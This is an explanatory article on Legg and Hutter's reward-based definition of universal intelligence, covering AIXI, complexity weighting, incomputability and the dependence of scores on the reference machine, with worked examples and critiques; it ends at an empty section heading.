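# Intelligence as reward maximisation across environments, and its measurement by total reward or learning speed

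## Agents, environments and reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives at each step that indicates how good its situation is. The field mostly produces algorithms, such as those for playing backgammon or controlling robots, but it also offers a definition of general intelligence as the degree to which a system can obtain reward in many different environments. The definition applies equally to a person, a rat or a program, regardless of what goes on inside it.

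The best-known version comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They put it informally as intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a measure for all kinds of systems, which ordinary intelligence tests cannot provide. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, which works poorly for machines because one machine may outperform another by orders of magnitude and the whole field keeps moving. Some tasks that once looked like hallmarks of intelligence, such as mental arithmetic, are also trivial for a computer. A general measure therefore has to start from something more abstract than a list of human abilities.

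### The loop

The starting point has two parts. The agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, including the rule that hands out reward. They take turns. The environment moves first and sends an observation together with a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's illustrations the agent might observe "cold" with a reward of 0, "warm" with a reward of 1 or "hot" with a reward of 0.3. The agent answers with an action from a finite list (left, right, up or down, say), the environment sends the next observation and reward, and so on. Written out in order, this gives the history:

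o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

where o stands for observation, r for reward and a for action.

The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far. The rule may involve chance. After the history o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂, the agent takes action a₂ with probability π(a₂ | o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂). The environment, written μ, likewise gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history. Legg and Hutter leave open how the policy and the environment work. The policy could be an algorithm that prints the digits of √e, or a human pushing buttons on a keyboard.

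One consequence is easy to miss. Because the policy takes in the whole history, learning does not replace one policy with another. "Guess 1 for ten rounds, then guess whatever has come up most often" is a single policy, and the learning lies in how its later actions depend on earlier events. (Much of reinforcement learning uses the word more narrowly, for a rule that maps the current state to an action and that the learner revises as it goes.)

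### The Two Coins Game

Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a gambling game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A player who guesses right keeps both coins, worth a dollar in total, and otherwise gets nothing. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the reward is 1 for a right guess or 0 for a wrong one.

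Two fair coins can land in four equally likely ways, and two of the four show exactly one head. Guessing 1 therefore wins half the time, and guessing 0 or 2 wins a quarter of the time. The best policy is to guess 1 for ever and ignore the history altogether. (The formula that Legg and Hutter print for this environment gives the whole chance of losing to each of the two losing results, so that its probabilities add up to more than one. The slip does not affect the example.)

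If the coins are biased, the history starts to matter. Suppose that each coin lands heads with the same probability p. Guessing 2 then wins with probability p², guessing 1 wins with probability 2p(1 − p), and 2 becomes the better guess once p exceeds two-thirds. A bias of 0.8 is enough to turn the best policy for fair coins into a poor one:

| Guess | Chance of winning, fair coins | Chance of winning, p = 0.8 |
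|---|---|---|
| 0 heads | 25% | 4% |
| 1 head | 50% | 32% |
| 2 heads | 25% | 64% |

The player isn't told that the coins are biased. A sensible player would start by guessing 1, count the heads, and switch to 2 once the count leaves little doubt about the bias. It would lose some money before switching, then earn 64 cents a round on average, while a player that kept guessing 1 would earn 32. No fixed guess does well with both pairs of coins, which is roughly why succeeding across many environments requires an ability to learn.

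### Exploring and exploiting

The game is easier than most environments in that the player sees the coins whatever it guesses, so every round gives it information about all three guesses. If the coins are covered, the player learns only whether it has won. A player who always guesses 1 and wins about 32% of the time can't tell whether the coins land heads 80% of the time or 20%, because both produce the same win rate. To find out, it has to guess 0 or 2 for a while, and if it picks the wrong one it will earn almost no reward in the meantime.

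An agent must choose between exploring, or trying actions to find out what they yield, and exploiting, or repeating whatever has yielded most so far. If it never explores, it may get only half the reward it could have had, but if it never stops exploring, it learns which action is best without making use of that knowledge. How much it should explore depends partly on how many rounds are left. Exploring is pointless in the last round, but with a thousand rounds left, a dozen wasted guesses barely reduce the total reward.

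### Total reward and the future

The obvious way to score an agent is to add up its rewards over some period, which gives its total reward (also called its return). The length of the period can determine which agent scores higher. Legg and Hutter compare two imaginary agents. One quickly finds a way to get 0.9 in every cycle and sticks to it. The other experiments for 80 cycles, averaging only 0.2, and then gets 1.0 every time. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second has 36. The second draws level at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it leads by 936 to 900 (a smaller lead than Legg and Hutter suggest when they write that it will by then be performing much better). Which agent is better depends on how much weight later reward gets relative to earlier reward.

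An earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), compares two agents in an environment that gives a reward equal to the agent's action, 0 or 1. One agent always picks at random. The other picks 0 for 100 cycles, picks 1 until cycle 5,000, and picks at random after that. The random agent is ahead at first, but the other later overtakes it. Legg and Hutter conclude that the two are equally successful in the long run. Both do average one half per cycle in the long run, but the second agent keeps an expected lead of 2,400 in total reward.

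Discounting is the standard way of making the preference explicit. One picks a number γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward that lies i steps ahead by γ to the power i. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps ahead is worth 0.7 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.42, and the same reward a hundred steps ahead is worth just over 0.004. The value of a policy π in an environment μ is then the expected discounted sum,

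V = (1/Γ) · E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …],

where E stands for the average over all the histories that the two could produce together, and Γ = γ + γ² + γ³ + … rescales the result so that it lies between 0 and 1.

With γ = 0.95, the agent that settles early scores about 0.90 and the agent that experiments for 80 cycles scores about 0.21. With γ = 0.999, the scores are 0.90 and 0.94, so the experimenter wins. Only the horizon, or how far into the future rewards count, has changed. Legg and Hutter put the effective horizon at 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 cycles for γ = 0.95 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

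A researcher training a robot can choose γ to suit the job, but a free parameter is awkward in a definition of intelligence. Every value of γ gives a different definition, and for any horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe, for example, but not for chess. Legg and Hutter consider replacing γⁱ with 1/i², which makes an agent look ahead in proportion to its age, much as a forty-year-old might plan for the next forty years but rarely further. They settle on something simpler, admitting only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, so that the plain sum is always finite and needs no discount. This removes the parameter, but there is still a preference between earlier and later reward, which now depends on how each environment spreads its limited reward over time.

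### Why a reward signal at all

The agent has to be given a goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to a single goal and make it impossible to test the agent on any other. Explaining the goal in words, as the instructions of an IQ test do, requires the agent to understand language, and Legg and Hutter point out that explanation has limited use even with a dog or a cat.

Psychologists who study animals have long rewarded the behaviour they want, usually with food, and let the animal work out what earned it. Edward Thorndike proposed the underlying principle in 1911, that animals become more likely to repeat behaviour that is closely followed by satisfaction. Legg and Hutter apply the same method to machines. The agent's goal is always to get more reward, but the tester decides what triggers the reward, so in a broader sense the goal can be almost anything, such as winning a game,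 solving a puzzle or guessing correctly about two coins. The environment includes both the task and the goal, so specifying a new environment is enough to set a new test.

The arrangement also suits what Legg and Hutter want to measure. Most intelligence tests are what they call static, meaning that they record which one-off problems a person can solve today. Someone with a great capacity to learn but little schooling may do badly on them. A dynamic test would give feedback after each attempt and measure how the person improves. Such a test takes up a lot of the tester's time and leaves more room for the tester's bias, but a program can act as the tester when the subject is a machine.

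Legg and Hutter admit that conveying a task through rewards instead of instructions confounds solving the task with learning what it is. Two players of the Two Coins Game might be equally good at probability, but only one knows the rules and guesses 1 from the first round. The other sees only numbers and payments, and must first discover that the payments depend on matching the number of heads. Over ten rounds the second player will probably earn less, and a tester could not tell from its total alone whether it was slow to work out the game or bad at playing it. Finding out what a situation rewards is arguably part of intelligence, and the definition in effect treats it that way, but the resulting score is not comparable with that of someone who had instructions. The argument about language also predates programs that follow written instructions. A tester could now state the task to a language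 model, but a measure meant to cover rats and very simple learning algorithms as well still cannot rely on instructions.

One could also object to placing reward in the environment, since the pain of touching a hot stove is in the person. Legg and Hutter largely concede this. They write that the most accurate picture would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. They include the goal system in the environment for simplicity. They don't include it in the agent because an agent that controlled its own reward could always give itself the maximum, which would make its score meaningless.

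### Where the definition came from

The formal work began in 2000, when Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* described an ideal agent, now known as AIXI, that maximises the expected sum of future rewards (he called them "credits") in an unknown environment. No computer can run AIXI, and Hutter's 2012 retrospective, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, classed it as a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm. The 2000 report also contained a way of ranking agents by intelligence. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from that ranking in a short sketch of 2005, the paper of 2006 and the long article of 2007.

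Legg and Hutter also tried to show that the measure agrees with what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they gathered some 70 informal definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from researchers in artificial intelligence. They based their own informal definition on three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it involves success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments.

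Many of the entries do fit. W. F. Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience" is close, and David Fogel's phrase about "adaptive behavior to meet goals in a range of environments" is closer still. Others fit less well because they don't mention a goal. Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and V. A. C. Henmon included "knowledge possessed". Legg and Hutter answer that abilities such as reasoning and understanding are implicit in their definition, since an agent without them would fail in many environments. That seems right, but it treats those abilities as means to success, and gives no reason to agree to someone who thinks intelligence consists in understanding. The survey does show that Legg and Hutter's definition is not eccentric, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It is a collection rather than a representative sample,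 it appeared after the measure it supports, and one of its 70-odd entries is their own definition.

Reward took on a larger role in 2021, when David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton published "Reward is enough". According to AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), their hypothesis is that maximising total reward might alone explain intelligence and its associated abilities. Glukhov (2022) replied that it cannot explain knowledge, language or imitation, among other things.

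## The Legg–Hutter definition of universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition into a formula for a single number, which they call the universal intelligence of an agent:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ is the Greek capital upsilon, and π is the agent's policy. The sum runs over a very large class of environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that shrinks as the environment becomes more complex. An agent scores highly if it collects a lot of reward in many environments, with simpler environments counting more.

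### The value of a policy

V is the expected sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, which needs no discounting because the definition only allows environments whose rewards add up to at most 1. The Two Coins Game doesn't qualify, because the winnings of a player who wins a dollar every other round grow without limit. It would qualify if the prize were half a dollar in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on.

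With coins that land heads 80% of the time, always guessing 2 is worth 0.64 in total and always guessing 1 is worth 0.32. A player who guesses 1 for ten rounds, notices the bias and switches to 2 also ends up with about 0.32, because the first ten rounds carry 99.9% of the money. If the game instead pays a tenth of a cent per win for 1,000 rounds and then stops, the same player can expect about 0.64. Both versions belong to the class, so Υ adds up results from some environments where slow learning greatly reduces the total and others where it makes little difference.

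In some environments, even a perfect agent collects much less reward than the limit of 1, and those environments have correspondingly little influence on the score.

### Every computable environment

Legg and Hutter want the class of environments to be as large as possible, so that their definition distinguishes adaptable agents from those that excel at only one task. They remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable opponent if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

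Legg and Hutter include only computable environments, meaning those for which some program can calculate the probability of each next observation and reward. The class of all environments that probability theory allows would be too big, because most of them have no finite description, so no computer could run them as tests, and most have little structure for an agent to learn. Computable environments can still involve chance. For example, no program can predict a series of fair coin tosses, but a very short one can calculate that heads has probability one half on each toss.

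Legg and Hutter answer the objection that the real world might not be computable by pointing out that no known law of physics is incomputable. Quantum computers can do some calculations faster than ordinary computers, but none that an ordinary computer could not finish given enough time. Even if physicists did find an incomputable process, a computable approximation would still describe the world very accurately in most situations, so an agent that copes with computable environments would probably cope with ours. This answer seems reasonable, and the choice of environment class has been less contentious than the choice of weights.

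### Why simple environments count for more

The class of environments is infinite, so some environments have to count for more than others. If all had the same weight above zero, the sum would be infinite for almost any agent. Adding up results from chess and coin-guessing also assumes that they are comparable, as *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out. Legg and Hutter describe the weighting of different abilities as a fundamental problem for human intelligence tests, and warn that the problem will arise again for their own definition.

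Legg and Hutter's solution starts from the fact that an agent doesn't know which environment it is in. It has only its history so far, and many hypotheses will usually fit that history equally well. The usual advice is to choose among them by Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data.

Intelligence tests implicitly rely on this principle. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, on the hypothesis that the kth number is 2k. But the formula 2k + 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4) fits just as well, because its second term is zero for each of the first four numbers (Legg and Hutter print it multiplied out). This formula makes the fifth number 58, which a tester would mark as wrong even though the data don't exclude it.

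Good reasoning can also lead to a bad result. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds, yes is plainly the sensible answer, but the questioner has decided to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure of intelligence should reward the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knew, and so should reward the correct use of Occam's razor, at least on average. Giving simple environments more weight does this, because an agent that bets on the simplest hypothesis is then right in the environments that count most toward its score.

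By this argument, following Occam's razor raises an agent's score on Υ, but that doesn't show that simple hypotheses are more often true. An agent that expected complexity would score badly on Υ even if the actual world suited it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper on making decisions with missing data, accepts the link between intelligence and performance across environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

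The theory of prediction provides a partial defence of simplicity weights. Solomonoff induction starts from the same kind of weights and revises them as data arrive. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states that it converges on correct beliefs about any computable source. If a predictor that already knew the source would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E + O(√E). A predictor that starts out favouring simplicity therefore recovers if the truth is complex. But convergence only requires that the true source had some weight to begin with, which many other weightings would also ensure. The result is a reason to think that simplicity weights are a safe starting point for a predictor, but a weaker reason for a tester to use them when adding up scores.

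Some preference among environments is unavoidable, though. Critics such as B. Edmonds have argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the "No Free Lunch" theorem. Under this theorem, roughly, all methods perform equally well when their results are averaged evenly over all problems. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem doesn't apply because their average is uneven. The reply works, but it makes the ranking of agents depend on how the environments are weighted.

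### Kolmogorov complexity

Legg and Hutter measure simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on some fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion 0s has low complexity because a short program can print 0 a trillion times. An irregular string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string itself can print it.

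Most strings are irregular. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

To measure the complexity of an environment, which is a set of probabilities rather than a string, one can number all the computable environments and take the complexity of that environment's number. Roughly, an environment is simple if a short program can simulate it. A program for the Two Coins Game needs only a few instructions. A program for chess must include the board, the moves of six kinds of piece, the rules for check and castling, and an opponent.

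The weight then follows from the length. Each bit of a program can take two values, so each additional bit halves the weight. One can picture someone writing a program by tossing a coin for every bit: the chance of producing a particular program of K bits is 2^(−K). An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The reference machine accepts only programs of which none is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of all the weights at or below 1. Since no V exceeds 1 either, Υ always lies between 0 and 1. (K also depends on the choice of reference machine, which can change the order in which agents rank.)

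### Complexity and difficulty

A complex environment can be easy, even though psychologists sometimes describe intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. Legg and Hutter give the example of an environment with many complex relationships between the agent's actions and what it observes, but in which the reward is always as high as possible whatever the agent does. A program that simulates this environment must be long, but the environment is as easy as possible because every policy is optimal, including doing nothing.

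They suggest calling a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex, so the environment above is complex but easy. It still gets a small weight, because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how the whole environment works, including the parts that don't affect reward. An agent could hold a badly wrong hypothesis about this environment without losing any reward. The weights are meant to favour agents that use Occam's razor correctly, so they have to depend on the complexity of the environment rather than that of its solution.

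If the weights favoured easy environments instead of simple ones, every environment that rewards agents whatever they do would be among the most heavily weighted, however complex it was. Each would add the same amount to every agent's score, so it wouldn't help to distinguish the agents. Complexity weights don't remove this problem entirely, because some of these environments are also very simple.

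### A sum with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist has mastered the most complex one and earns no reward in the others. A generalist does fairly well in the two simpler ones and poorly in the third.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
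| 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.031 | 0.216 |

The generalist scores about seven times as much. Without the weights, the generalist would score 1.2 and the specialist 1.0, so most of the gap comes from the weighting. The specialist already gets all the reward available in its one environment, so it can improve only by learning something new. If it had mastered the 2-bit environment instead, it would have scored 0.25 and beaten the generalist. A narrow agent scores badly when its specialty is complex, as the tasks people build specialised machines to do usually are.

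### From a random agent to a planner

Legg and Hutter check the formula against intuition by ranking a series of agents. Because nobody can calculate Υ, they argue only about which agent has the higher score.

Legg and Hutter rank an agent that picks its actions at random below every other agent that isn't trying to do badly. It misses every regularity, however obvious, but still scores above zero because some environments reward it anyway. Deep Blue also scores very low. It does extremely well at chess, but the chess environment has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing useful in any other.

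They rank a simple learner above both. It keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action for each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the highest average reward for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. The method is crude, but it can exploit simple regularities in many environments.

In one environment, the agent can go up or down and gets a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k if its action differs from the previous one, so the best policy is to alternate. The table learner does not remember its last action, and the observation never changes, so it cannot tell which way it went. A learner whose table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards can discover the rule, so Legg and Hutter rank it higher.

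The ranking is sensible, but this environment supports it less strongly than they suggest. If the first action counts as cycle 1, an agent that alternates from the start collects 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, or 1/2 in total. The environment has given out 94% of that by the end of cycle 5, so a learner that needs five cycles to fill in its table can gain very little from what it has learned. The larger table would help much more in an environment that gave the same small reward in each of a thousand cycles.

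The next agent also plans ahead. Legg and Hutter illustrate the advantage of this with a playground slide. In each cycle, an agent at the bottom can rest, for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb, for a reward of 0. Once at the top, it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, for a reward of 2^(−k). An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, while one that adds up the next two will climb.

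Always resting yields 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + …, which comes to 1/16. Climbing at every opportunity yields nothing in the odd cycles and 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … in the even ones, which comes to 1/3, more than five times as much. (These sums treat the first action as earning its reward in cycle 1. In the formal set-up the environment moves first, so the first action gets its answer in cycle 2. Every total is then half as large, and the ratios don't change.)

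The learners in the series never rest or climb all the time, because they act at random in a tenth of cycles and half of those random actions go against their usual choice. Assuming that each agent behaves in its settled way from the start, the totals are:

| Behaviour at the bottom of the slide | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always rests | 0.063 |
| Rests 95% of the time (short-sighted learner) | 0.082 |
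| Acts at random | 0.225 |
| Climbs 95% of the time (planner) | 0.324 |
| Always climbs | 0.333 |

The planner does nearly as well as possible. But the random agent beats the short-sighted learner by almost three to one, because it climbs half the time by chance. Legg and Hutter assert that the table learner does better than the random agent in almost all environments, but one of the two environments they describe in detail is an exception. Their ranking is probably still right for the infinite sum as a whole, since a learner can exploit many more regularities than it is harmed by, but they don't prove it.

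Legg and Hutter admit that comparisons become harder with more sophisticated agents, and hardest with people. A person should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, and most computable environments are nothing like the world those senses evolved for. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a human's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, and leave the question to experiment.

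### AIXI

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, is at the top of the series, with the highest possible Υ. In effect, Υ is an agent's average reward in an environment μ drawn at random with probability 2^(−K(μ)). An agent that maximises Υ should therefore treat its environment as if it came from such a draw.

AIXI starts by assigning every computable environment μ a prior probability of 2^(−K(μ)). As its history grows, it uses the ordinary rules of probability to raise the probability of environments that predicted the history well and lower that of the others. Before each action, it considers every possible future, including its own best response to whatever might happen, and averages the total reward over all the environments that are still possible. It then takes the action with the highest average.

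In the three-environment example, AIXI would start with odds of 8 to 4 to 1 on the 2-bit, 3-bit and 5-bit environments. If its first observation ruled out the 2-bit environment and was equally likely in the other two, the odds between those two would remain 4 to 1. AIXI would then choose its action mainly to suit the 3-bit environment, unless the choice made a much larger difference to reward in the 5-bit one.

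AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore. Trying an unfamiliar action may reveal which environment AIXI is in, and the expected future reward it maximises already includes the benefit of knowing this. AIXI therefore explores only when it expects to gain more reward from the information than it gives up to get it.

AIXI has the highest weighted average, but it doesn't do best in every environment. Suppose an agent faces two unmarked doors. One leads to plentiful reward and the other to none, and there is no way back. An agent built for this environment always takes the rewarding door, while AIXI has to guess. That specialised agent would always choose wrongly if the doors were swapped, so no single agent is certain to do well in both versions.

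Legg and Hutter define the upper limit of universal intelligence as AIXI's score. They derived Υ from an earlier ranking that Hutter had built around AIXI, so AIXI's top score is not evidence that Υ measures intelligence. Their less circular argument is that an agent with the maximum score is capable of a great deal, because Hutter has proved that AIXI's performance approaches the optimum in every kind of environment where this is possible for a general agent, including standard problems of prediction and classification.

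The proof of eventual success gives no useful limit on how long an agent may need to become capable. Suppose one of a million buttons gives a reward. It takes only about 20 bits to specify which one, but any agent that doesn't know in advance will need about half a million attempts on average to find it.

AIXI also has unlimited computing power, and Υ does not penalise an agent for using it. Legg and Hutter considered several definitions of intelligence as success with limited resources, and rejected the resource condition as either superfluous or wrong. They argued that the definition needn't mention limits if resources are always limited in practice, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that a rat with human abilities would not strike us as more intelligent than a human merely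 because its brain was smaller. Leaving resources out fits the ordinary use of the word "intelligence", but it lets an agent that tries every possibility score as highly as one that finds the answer quickly, provided that they choose the same actions.

### A definition that nobody can compute

No program can calculate Υ, mainly because no program can calculate K. Proving that a program is the shortest that does a certain job requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those keep running, and there is no general method for telling whether they will ever stop. Searching for shorter programs can improve an estimate of K, but one can never be sure of having found the shortest. The sum that defines Υ also has infinitely many terms.

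AIXI is incomputable for the same reason. Leike and Hutter prove that no program can even approximate it by producing a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, whether or not anyone could tell when it had settled. They argue that an ideal must be approximable in this way to guide practical research.

Leike and Hutter give two reasons. The first is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and finding out that they are tied is too hard, even though it doesn't matter which one AIXI then takes. They avoid this problem by accepting any action within a small margin of the best. The second is that the usual definition of value over an infinite future depends on the agent surviving for ever, so they define value step by step instead. The resulting agent is almost as good as AIXI, and a program can approximate it in the sense they require. These changes make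 AIXI a more coherent ideal, but it is still impractical because the program could take an impossibly long time to settle.

Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, which need not be a test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of an infinite random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests and accept that a sequence which passes them might still contain a pattern. If one defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. In the same way, someone could build a machine to pass any fixed set of intelligence tests. They argue that it is better to keep the demanding definition and look for better tests.

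The comparison is a good defence against the complaint that a definition must be easy to apply, but it doesn't show that this definition is the right one. An agent's universal intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine, unlike the randomness of an infinite sequence under the standard definition. In practice, a test has to replace K with something computable and use a finite sample of environments, so two reasonable tests may disagree, and nobody can calculate the true value to see which is closer.

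### Human-level and superhuman AI on one scale

The definition is now also used to discuss how far AI might progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses a "Legg–Hutter score" to describe a continuum from present systems to AIXI. Legg and Hutter are among the report's fourteen authors.

Genewein and colleagues pick out three points on the continuum. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every area of human activity. In their example, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and perhaps ten times faster. The third point is AIXI, the end of the continuum, which real systems could only approach from below.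 Because the score varies continuously, they see no need to fix exact thresholds for AGI and ASI, as long as there is a large difference between the two.

Most of the report concerns the stretch between those points. It describes four routes that developers could follow at the same time:

- using more computing power and data, with larger models
- finding new kinds of algorithm
- combining many AI systems into groups that are more capable than their members
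- having AI systems speed up AI research itself

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. They also list things that could slow progress, including shortages of good training data, the cost of chips and energy, and the difficulty of testing systems that are better than human experts. They don't predict when ASI will arrive, but they think it possible that progress will keep accelerating after AGI. They make these estimates without calculating Υ for any system.

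AIXI plays a somewhat larger part as a theoretical model. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a very large model to predict text may roughly approximate how AIXI predicts its environment, and that developers could then add planning. If so, current methods might go a long way towards ASI, though Genewein and colleagues call the arguments for this "neither complete nor conclusive". They also say that comparing AIXI with a finished language model would be unfair, since AIXI starts without data. A fair comparison would either use the method that trained the model or give AIXI the same training data first. They acknowledge that AIXI is incomputable and so doesn't belong to the class of environments it considers possible. It therefore can't represent itself as part of the world or take account of another AIXI, although recent work has extended the theory to deal with this.

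Genewein and colleagues say their use of the score is "not literal". They intend it as a formal basis for thinking about intelligence over wider and wider sets of tasks. They say that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of present and future human interest, but that excluding the rest outright would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI.

The qualification matters because the definitions of AGI and ASI refer to tasks that people care about, while Υ gives most weight to the environments with the shortest programs. A system could move from AGI to ASI by getting much better at medicine, law and engineering, which would all need very long programs to simulate, and its Υ might hardly change. In 2007, Legg and Hutter also didn't know whether a human would score higher than some fairly ordinary learning algorithms. Without knowing that, one can't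 place human-level AI on the scale, so the continuum in the report is an analogy rather than a measurement.

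## How the weighting of environments decides the score

How long a program has to be depends on the machine that runs it. Chess takes many instructions on an ordinary computer, but on a computer with the rules of chess built in, a single bit could start a game. Universal intelligence therefore has a value only relative to a reference machine. Legg and Hutter nonetheless call it objective, writing that it "does not depend on any subjective criteria". They base it on computation because, unlike IQ test questions, computation isn't the product of a particular culture. They admit that a different reference machine can change how agents compare, so the claim to objectivity depends on how large those changes can be.

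### The invariance theorem

The main reassurance is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other, given the right translator. Suppose the shortest program for some environment takes 100 bits on machine U, and a 30-bit translator makes machine W behave like U. Then W needs at most 130 bits for the same environment. The same translator works for every program, so no environment's complexity on W exceeds its complexity on U by more than 30 bits. A translator in the other direction sets a similar limit on how much shorter programs can be on W than on U.

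This is enough for some purposes, such as Solomonoff induction, the example Leike and Hutter (2015) give in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. When Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence that follows a computable rule, its number of errors is at most proportional to the complexity of the sequence, so changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors.

Υ is more sensitive because it uses K as an exponent. Adding 20 bits to K divides the weight by 2²⁰, or about a million. If every environment gained 20 bits, all scores would shrink in proportion and the ranking would stay the same. But the theorem only limits how much each K can change, so the program for one environment could get 20 bits longer while the program for another got 20 bits shorter. That would change their relative weight by a factor of about a trillion.

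Far smaller differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose that environment A takes 1 bit on machine U and 8 bits on machine W, while environment B takes 8 bits on U and 1 bit on W. One specialist gets the full reward of 1 in A and nothing in B, and another does the opposite. A generalist gets 0.6 in both. Leaving all other environments aside, the scores are:

| Agent | Score on U | Score on W |
|---|---|---|
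| Specialist in A | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| Specialist in B | 0.004 | 0.500 |
| Generalist | 0.302 | 0.302 |

The specialists swap ranks, and each beats the other by 128 to 1 on one of the machines. Yet no complexity has changed by more than 7 bits, a very small constant by the theorem's standards. The generalist keeps its score, which gives some support to Legg and Hutter's expectation that switching between simple reference machines would matter little for highly capable agents. They also expected their ranking of simple agents to stay the same under any natural choice of machine, but they didn't define "natural".

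### A machine built around one environment

In the example, each machine happened to suit one of the specialists. Hibbard (2008) showed in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that one can build a universal machine to favour any chosen environment. On his machine, the one-bit program "1" runs the favoured environment. Running anything else requires a long row of zeros, say 21, followed by a program for an ordinary machine. Programs with a shorter row of zeros never finish.

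The favoured environment then has a weight of one half, and all the others together weigh less than a millionth, so an agent's universal intelligence is almost exactly half its reward in the favoured environment. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue moves from near the bottom of Legg and Hutter's ranking to near the top. The machine is still universal, since it can run every program that an ordinary machine can, and the invariance theorem holds for it with a constant of 21 bits in one direction.

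Summing over every computable environment therefore gives little protection against bias. Hibbard points out that a finite number of environments determine all but a tiny part of the score on any machine, because the weights have a finite total. He also doubts that short programs should count for more. He argues that preferring them makes sense in Solomonoff induction, where programs are an agent's answers, but here they are the tests an agent faces, and longer programs make harder tests. He concedes that the weights must eventually shrink towards zero if there are infinitely many environments.

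### How far AIXI can fall

AIXI has the highest possible score only if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Leike and Hutter proved that with a different machine, its score can be close to the lowest possible. They use a slightly different version of Υ, which discounts future reward and allows a single environment to have more than half the total weight.

Suppose that AIXI, built for an ordinary reference machine, begins with some action a. Consider an environment in which starting with a leads to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever, and starting with anything else leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 for ever. A short program can simulate this environment, since it only has to compare the first action with a. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9% of the weight. Under such a weighting, the same AIXI will score at most 0.001, while any agent that always starts with a different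 action will score at least 0.999.

The example is contrived, because the environment was designed specifically to punish AIXI. But the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent was supposed to hold without anyone choosing which environments to favour, and the example shows that it does not. Hibbard had sketched a similar argument in 2008, with an environment that gives AIXI no reward for its first n steps and gives a rival full reward.

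### The dogmatic prior

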